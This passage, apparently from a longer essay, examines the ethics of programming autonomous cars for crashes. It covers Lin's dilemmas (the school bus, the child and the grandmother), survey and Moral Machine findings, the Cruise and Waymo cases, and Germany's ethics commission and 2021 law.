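Lin extended his claim to machine learning in *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), an article for the think tank New America. He argued that a car's response is predetermined even if the car learned it from data. That may be true, but the response isn't necessarily premeditated, because the engineers may never have thought about the situation and may not be able to say what the car would do in it. They are more clearly responsible for how they trained and tested the car than for a particular swerve, much like the makers of military robots that keep learning after they leave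 the factory.

### Spiders in space

Lin argues in The Atlantic that programmers must tell the car what to do in every situation they can foresee. This is his reply to the common complaint that crash dilemmas hardly ever happen. In the chapter he compares his thought experiments to sending spiders into space to find out how weightlessness affects their webs. The experiment isolates one variable, so it doesn't matter that spiders don't naturally live in space.

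The comparison with spiders is a good defence of thought experiments, but not of the whole argument. An unrealistic case can test a principle, such as the principle that only the number of deaths matters. But to persuade a carmaker to write code for crash optimisation, Lin also needs to show that real cars will sometimes have to choose between victims, which an unrealistic case can't do. For that he has to rely on the example of the deer and the car close behind.

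Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, rejects the objection about rarity, because over enough driving even rare situations will occur. He worries instead that a true dilemma requires both an unavoidable crash and a car that can still control who gets hurt, and that these conditions may not occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it has no such control. If it is working and moving slowly, it does, but hitting a wall might only injure its passenger while hitting a pedestrian might kill. At a speed where the wall would kill the passenger too, the car may no longer have enough control to avoid anything. Himmelreich admits that this depends on engineering facts he can't settle. His argument weakens examples that trade one life for another more than it weakens Lin's conclusion, because weighing a passenger's broken arm against a pedestrian's life is still a value judgement,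 even if an easy one.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that the dilemmas would be relevant even if they never happened, just as we can use the ideal gas law to predict how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An autonomous car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do it. Most people would probably agree with Keeling that it doesn't have to, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die.

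Critics also say that cars can't recognise the people involved. Lin admits that the idea of a car telling an eight-year-old from an 80-year-old is outlandish, though he thinks better facial recognition might make it possible. But his argument also applies to a car that can only tell a bicycle from a lorry, because that car still needs a policy about how close to pass each one.

### From certain deaths to everyday risk

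Nyholm and Smids argue that uncertainty about the outcome is a more serious difference between real driving and the trolley problem. They imagine a lorry heading straight for a car with five passengers, which can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car can't determine for certain how much the loaded lorry weighs, whether its driver will brake at the last moment, how slippery the road is, or whether the man will jump clear. Many people would refuse to kill him to save the five but might accept giving him a 1% chance of death, a comparison the trolley problem doesn't include.

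Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. For each action, the car multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Trolley cases help to settle the values, which the calculation requires. This seems right, but we can't learn from a case in which every outcome is certain how bad it is to impose a small risk on someone who never agreed to it, and most of what cars do to people in traffic is impose such risks. The objection also applies less to Lin than it may seem, because his deer example already uses probabilities as well as harms.

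Himmelreich would rather start with ordinary driving. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), he recalled his surprise that engineers at Stanford spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was the easy question. But a car that slows down more at crossings protects pedestrians and delays everyone else, and a small change in speed across a whole fleet affects many crossings.

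Lin has moved in the same direction. In *Autonomous Navigation*, a piece for Forbes, he set crash dilemmas aside because they had proved "easily misunderstood and distracting", and wrote about routes instead. Navigation apps such as Waze usually choose the fastest route, which may have more junctions and left turns, and they can send streams of cars past children playing on quiet streets. In the New America article, he asked whether an app should avoid poorer neighbourhoods if they have more recorded crime or accidents. Avoiding them could hurt local shops, and heavy policing may have inflated the crime figures.

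The same article uses an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall. A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a highway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. The self-driving car could stay in the centre of its lane, move away from the truck, or move away from the small car, whose occupants are more vulnerable. Lin thinks all three are defensible. But moving away from the truck shifts some risk onto the people in the small car, who haven't consented to it and probably don't know about it.

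Lin's subject changed more than his argument. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Ethics and Autonomous Cars*, he said that any design that trades hitting one object against hitting another requires a judgement about how much weight to give each. In 2018 he repeated this almost word for word, but extended it to moving away from one object and towards another. The addition makes the argument stronger because it now applies whenever a car has to position itself in its lane, without requiring an unavoidable crash or a car that can choose what to hit at the last second.

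### What the crashes show

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, lists some early accidents. By 2015, people driving ordinary cars had bumped into self-driving ones in about 20 minor accidents. In 2016, a Google car caused a collision with a bus, and a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky and killed its driver. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. These cases show that such cars crash, but not that the crashes were unavoidable. The Tesla crashed because it failed to detect the truck, not because of how it chose between options.

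In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. This is good evidence that the cars were not making the roads safer for their passengers by putting those groups at greater risk. It can't show how a car would choose between two people in the crashes that remain, or whether a different lane position would have distributed the benefits more fairly.

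The best-known recent case differs from the usual scenarios. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Investigators hired by Cruise concluded that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

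The first impact is close to what Lin had in mind, with a person suddenly appearing just ahead of a moving car. The dragging was not a dilemma, because the car could have stayed where it was. It followed a rule that usually makes sense, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Weighting lives differently would not have helped, because the car had not detected the person underneath it. But engineers also have to decide how sure a car must be that nobody is there before it moves. If they require near certainty, more cars will block the road after minor bumps, perhaps in front of an ambulance. Testing can estimate how often each setting will go wrong, but engineers must still judge how many blocked roads to accept to prevent one person from being dragged.

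## Whom a car should protect: numbers, fairness and consent

If a car sometimes has to choose who bears a risk, its makers need a principle for choosing. In his 2016 chapter, Lin considers several principles that most people would accept and, for each one, looks for a crash in which it gives a troubling result.

### A child or a grandmother

In a hypothetical crash, an autonomous car must swerve left and hit an eight-year-old girl or swerve right and hit an 80-year-old grandmother. Whoever it hits will die, and going straight would kill both. Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her, and the grandmother might even agree. Lin objects that choosing this way is age discrimination. The code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its more than 430,000 members not to discriminate by age, race, sex or disability. Lin accepts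 that age is sometimes relevant, as when a film needs a child actor, but he thinks it isn't relevant here.

The code is weak support for this. It tells engineers to treat people fairly, but someone who would spare the girl may think that doing so is fair, because the grandmother has already lived 72 years longer. Lin says that choosing by age here seems "the same evil" as choosing by race. But a preference for one race favours the same people all their lives, whereas everyone who reaches 80 was once eight and would have been favoured then.

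The car could instead choose at random, which would give each of them an equal chance. This troubles Lin too, because it leaves a life to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one person over the other. But the main reason he discusses is age, which he has just said shouldn't count. If he is right about that, a random choice ignores nothing important. He may be unsure whether age counts, but then he is too confident in his charge of discrimination.

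### Helmets, a truck and a takeover

In a case that Lin takes from Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a car that minimises harm should hit the other one. That penalises the rider who took care. Lin worries that some riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, and that fewer people would buy cars known for safety. The effect on helmet use would probably be small, since a helmet helps in almost any crash and would make its wearer a target only in very rare ones. But the policy would be unfair even if nobody changed their behaviour. Lin points out that anyone who says the rider without a helmet deserves to be hit for being reckless is arguing about justice, not about the amount of harm.

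Another principle is that a car should avoid a crash if it easily can. Lin imagines a car waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to rear-end the car, which might give the passenger whiplash. The car turns right to get out of the way. The truck continues through the intersection and kills two of the children.

Lin thinks the car killed the children, as if it had taken away a shield that someone was holding against gunfire. A closer comparison might be a person who ducks, so that a bullet hits whoever is standing behind. The children didn't own the car, as they might a shield, and many people would say that it let them die. The manoeuvre was still wrong, because it prevented a minor injury but led to two deaths. A programmer could fix the rule by requiring the escape to be safe for everyone nearby, though the car would then have to predict where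 the truck would go next.

In the last of these cases, a person driving the car manually is about to run over five pedestrians. The crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves in the only direction it can, killing one pedestrian. The takeover is better if only the number of deaths matters. But if killing is worse than letting die, the carmaker may be responsible for that one death, whereas the driver would have been responsible for the five. Lin finds it defensible to design the car either to take control or to leave it with the driver.

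That distinction is hard to apply here. The system may be like Thomson's bystander at the switch, but if the car and its driver count as one agent, it is more like Foot's tram driver and should swerve.

### The school bus

Lin's most detailed case is about self-sacrifice. Your car is driving you along a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver comes round the corner, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and certainly kill you.

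The collision would endanger 30 people, including you. Lin supposes that their average risk of dying is one in three, so the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would kill only you. A car that minimises expected deaths should therefore sacrifice you, as it should whenever the average risk of dying in the collision is more than one in 30.

Lin then replaces the bus with a car carrying five people, so the collision endangers six. He says that at "the same average odds of death, one in 10", the expected number of deaths is only 0.6, and the car should stay on the road. But he had used odds of one in three for the bus. At those odds, the second collision would kill two people on average, and going over the cliff would again mean fewer expected deaths.

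| Collision with | People at risk | Expected deaths at one in ten | Expected deaths at one in three | Risk at which the cliff is equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 30 | 3 | 10 | One in 30 |
| Car carrying five people | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | One in six |

The slip doesn't affect Lin's method or his break-even points. His contrast between the bus and the car also holds if the risk is one in ten for both, or anywhere between one in 30 and one in six. But it fails at the risk he first chose. The corrected figure also makes the principle more demanding than his example suggests. At one in three, it requires your car to drive off the cliff even to avoid a car with three people in it.

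Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?* quotes Lin as not wanting his car to trade his life "just to save one or two others", though he thought it plainly wrong for a car to protect its owner however many others would die. The expected number of deaths isn't all that matters. It is the same whether a car exposes 30 people to a one-in-30 chance of death each or kills its occupant for certain, but most people would not be indifferent between the two, especially if they were the occupant.

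Lin is most struck by the lack of consent in this case. He calls going off the cliff "perhaps noble if voluntary, but criminal if not". A driver who chose to do it might be a hero, but it is different if a car does it to a passenger who never knew it was possible.

### What openness can do

Lin thinks several answers may be defensible, and he doesn't say which one a carmaker should program. For him, what matters is how well the maker can defend its choice. He therefore thinks carmakers should explain their reasoning in advance, which he compares to "showing one's math". They should also warn customers that a car may sacrifice them, and warn everyone else that they could become victims even if they never ride in one.

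This would do some good. A carmaker that left out the takeover system just to avoid being sued would find that hard to admit in public. A buyer who knows that a car may drive off a cliff to save a bus, and buys it anyway, has accepted the risk, much as a patient does by agreeing to an operation. But pedestrians haven't bought the car, and telling them that it may hit one of them to save five warns them without asking their permission. They can refuse the risk only by staying away from roads.

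Openness also doesn't settle which answer a carmaker should program. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, recount that Mercedes-Benz announced it would put the safety of its cars' occupants first and drew heavy public criticism. The company had told people what to expect, as Lin recommends, but they could still reasonably think the policy was wrong.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

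Telling buyers that a car might sacrifice its occupants may also put them off. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% of 451 people approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

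A third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to think the sacrifice was moral. But on a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

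In his 2015 NPR interview, Lin doubted that people's survey answers match what they would really choose. He thought people would ride in a car that might sacrifice them, because they already ride with human drivers, who instinctively turn away from a crash and expose their passengers to it. His doubt about surveys is fair, since the participants earned 25 cents each for judging cars they couldn't buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The comparison with human drivers is less convincing, because Lin himself insists that a reflex is different from a decision made in advance.

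A later survey of 460 people by Sui, which Milford and colleagues summarise, suggests a compromise. Participants were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others or to sacrifice five people for one pedestrian. They preferred, and said they would rather buy, a car that minimises deaths when only pedestrians are in danger but follows a different rule when its own passengers are.

### Forty million decisions

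In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game to ask a much wider range of questions. Players saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and clicked the one they preferred. The game varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

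Players most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so most players would presumably have rejected Lin's view of the girl and the grandmother. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

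The players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They also knew for certain who the characters were and who would die, which a real car wouldn't know. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as decisive. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine* reports a 2025 laboratory experiment in which 34 participants also preferred to save more lives and to save humans over pets. They rated a car's decision as more acceptable when it matched their own, which makes it harder for a carmaker to satisfy everyone with one policy.

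A more basic criticism is that a popular answer can be wrong. The critique *Machine Ethics* points out that we don't teach children ethics by telling them to imitate the majority. In the survey, for example, players in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of higher status. If carmakers followed local opinion, their cars would protect the rich most in the countries where the poor are already worst off.

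The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes some researchers who want to base a car's choices on the decisions people make in the same situation. That would make cars more predictable, but it would also copy the panicked reactions that Lin wants programmers to improve on.

Researchers now also use the Moral Machine results to assess language models and the robots they control. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' choices are from the human averages. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts the national results to dilemmas for robots. On its scale, where 0 is the weakest preference in any ranked country and 1 the strongest, the preference for sparing the young is 0.63 in the United States and 0.10 in China. These comparisons can show that a model's judgements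 are unusual, but not that they are bad.

### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, chaired by a former constitutional judge. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), its report, set out 20 rules. Cars should avoid dilemmas by driving defensively, and should damage property or hit an animal if that will prevent injury to a person. In an unavoidable crash, they must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex.

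This supports Lin's objection to sparing the girl because of her age, but it doesn't determine which way the car should swerve. When several people are already in imminent danger, the commission thought it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest, though its members didn't fully agree. The car should therefore probably swerve and choose its direction without regard to age, which is close to the random choice that troubled Lin.

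The commission forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, published by the Technical University of Munich, a commission member contrasts such programming with the German ruling on hijacked airliners, because the people on a plane are identifiable, unlike the victims of a future crash. The commission compares the programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces the risk to everyone.

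It adds the condition that the programming must reduce every road user's risk equally. This helps with one of Lin's cases, because riders who wear helmets could tell in advance that a policy of hitting them would work against them. Taken strictly, though, the condition would exclude almost any policy, because even a rule that saves the larger group does less for people who usually walk alone.

The commission also discusses a car on a hillside road that must either go over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead, and cites Lin's chapter. Like Lin, its members were troubled that a programmer would make this decision for the person in the car. But Lin thinks self-sacrifice might be justified if carmakers explained it beforehand. The commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, and that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.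 It doesn't explain how a car on the cliff road could respect both principles. In Lin's version the children are travelling by bus, so they may not count as uninvolved.

Germany put part of this into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to bring driverless vehicles into regular use, at first only in defined areas. The resulting Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If a crash will unavoidably endanger one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Lin had doubted that German law could allow a car to choose between people by age, and the Act rules it out. But the number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic, so the Act doesn't settle whether a car should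 sacrifice one person to save several.

### Who should decide

In a 2019 interview republished by CEVAST, a Prague centre for the study of values in science and technology, Lin said that companies generally make these decisions now, and regulators step in when a product could be dangerous. He thought this arrangement seemed right, but he also wanted ethicists to contribute their expertise, as architects do when someone builds a house. He said that how to program a car is ultimately "a political decision that must include buy-in from the general public", though he added that the public is clearly not always right.

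The people who build autonomous cars disagree about whom a car should protect, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing autonomous vehicles, and varied the details of two crash scenarios to see what would change their minds. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, and ten to obeying the rules of the road. Eight refused to let a car swerve onto the pavement to save its passenger, whatever the details, because the passenger had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian hadn't. Three insisted on protecting the passenger. Five would have considered whether the potential victims were good people or valuable to society. The interviews weren't uniform enough to show how common each view is among engineers, but they suggest that a car's policy could depend on who designed it.

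Lin also said that ethicists don't have to agree on the right moral theory before they can give practical advice. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Goodness behind a wheel*. They asked 457 professional ethicists to judge ordinary traffic situations, such as a parent speeding up at a yellow light to get a child to school. The ethicists' preferred theories made no detectable difference to their judgements. However, the situations involved human drivers and low stakes, and the factor with the largest effect, the driver's character, is hard to apply to a car. Ethicists who read a description also rated breaking the traffic rule as more acceptable than obeying it, while those who watched a video did the opposite. The format of a public consultation could also affect its results.

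A political decision would at least let pedestrians vote against a policy that put passengers first, even if they never bought a car. They have no say when a carmaker just publishes its reasoning. But a majority could also vote to spare the young at the expense of the old, and the children at Lin's intersection couldn't vote at all. Public approval therefore can't be enough by itself. The German ban on choosing by age would protect the grandmother even if most voters wanted the car to hit her.
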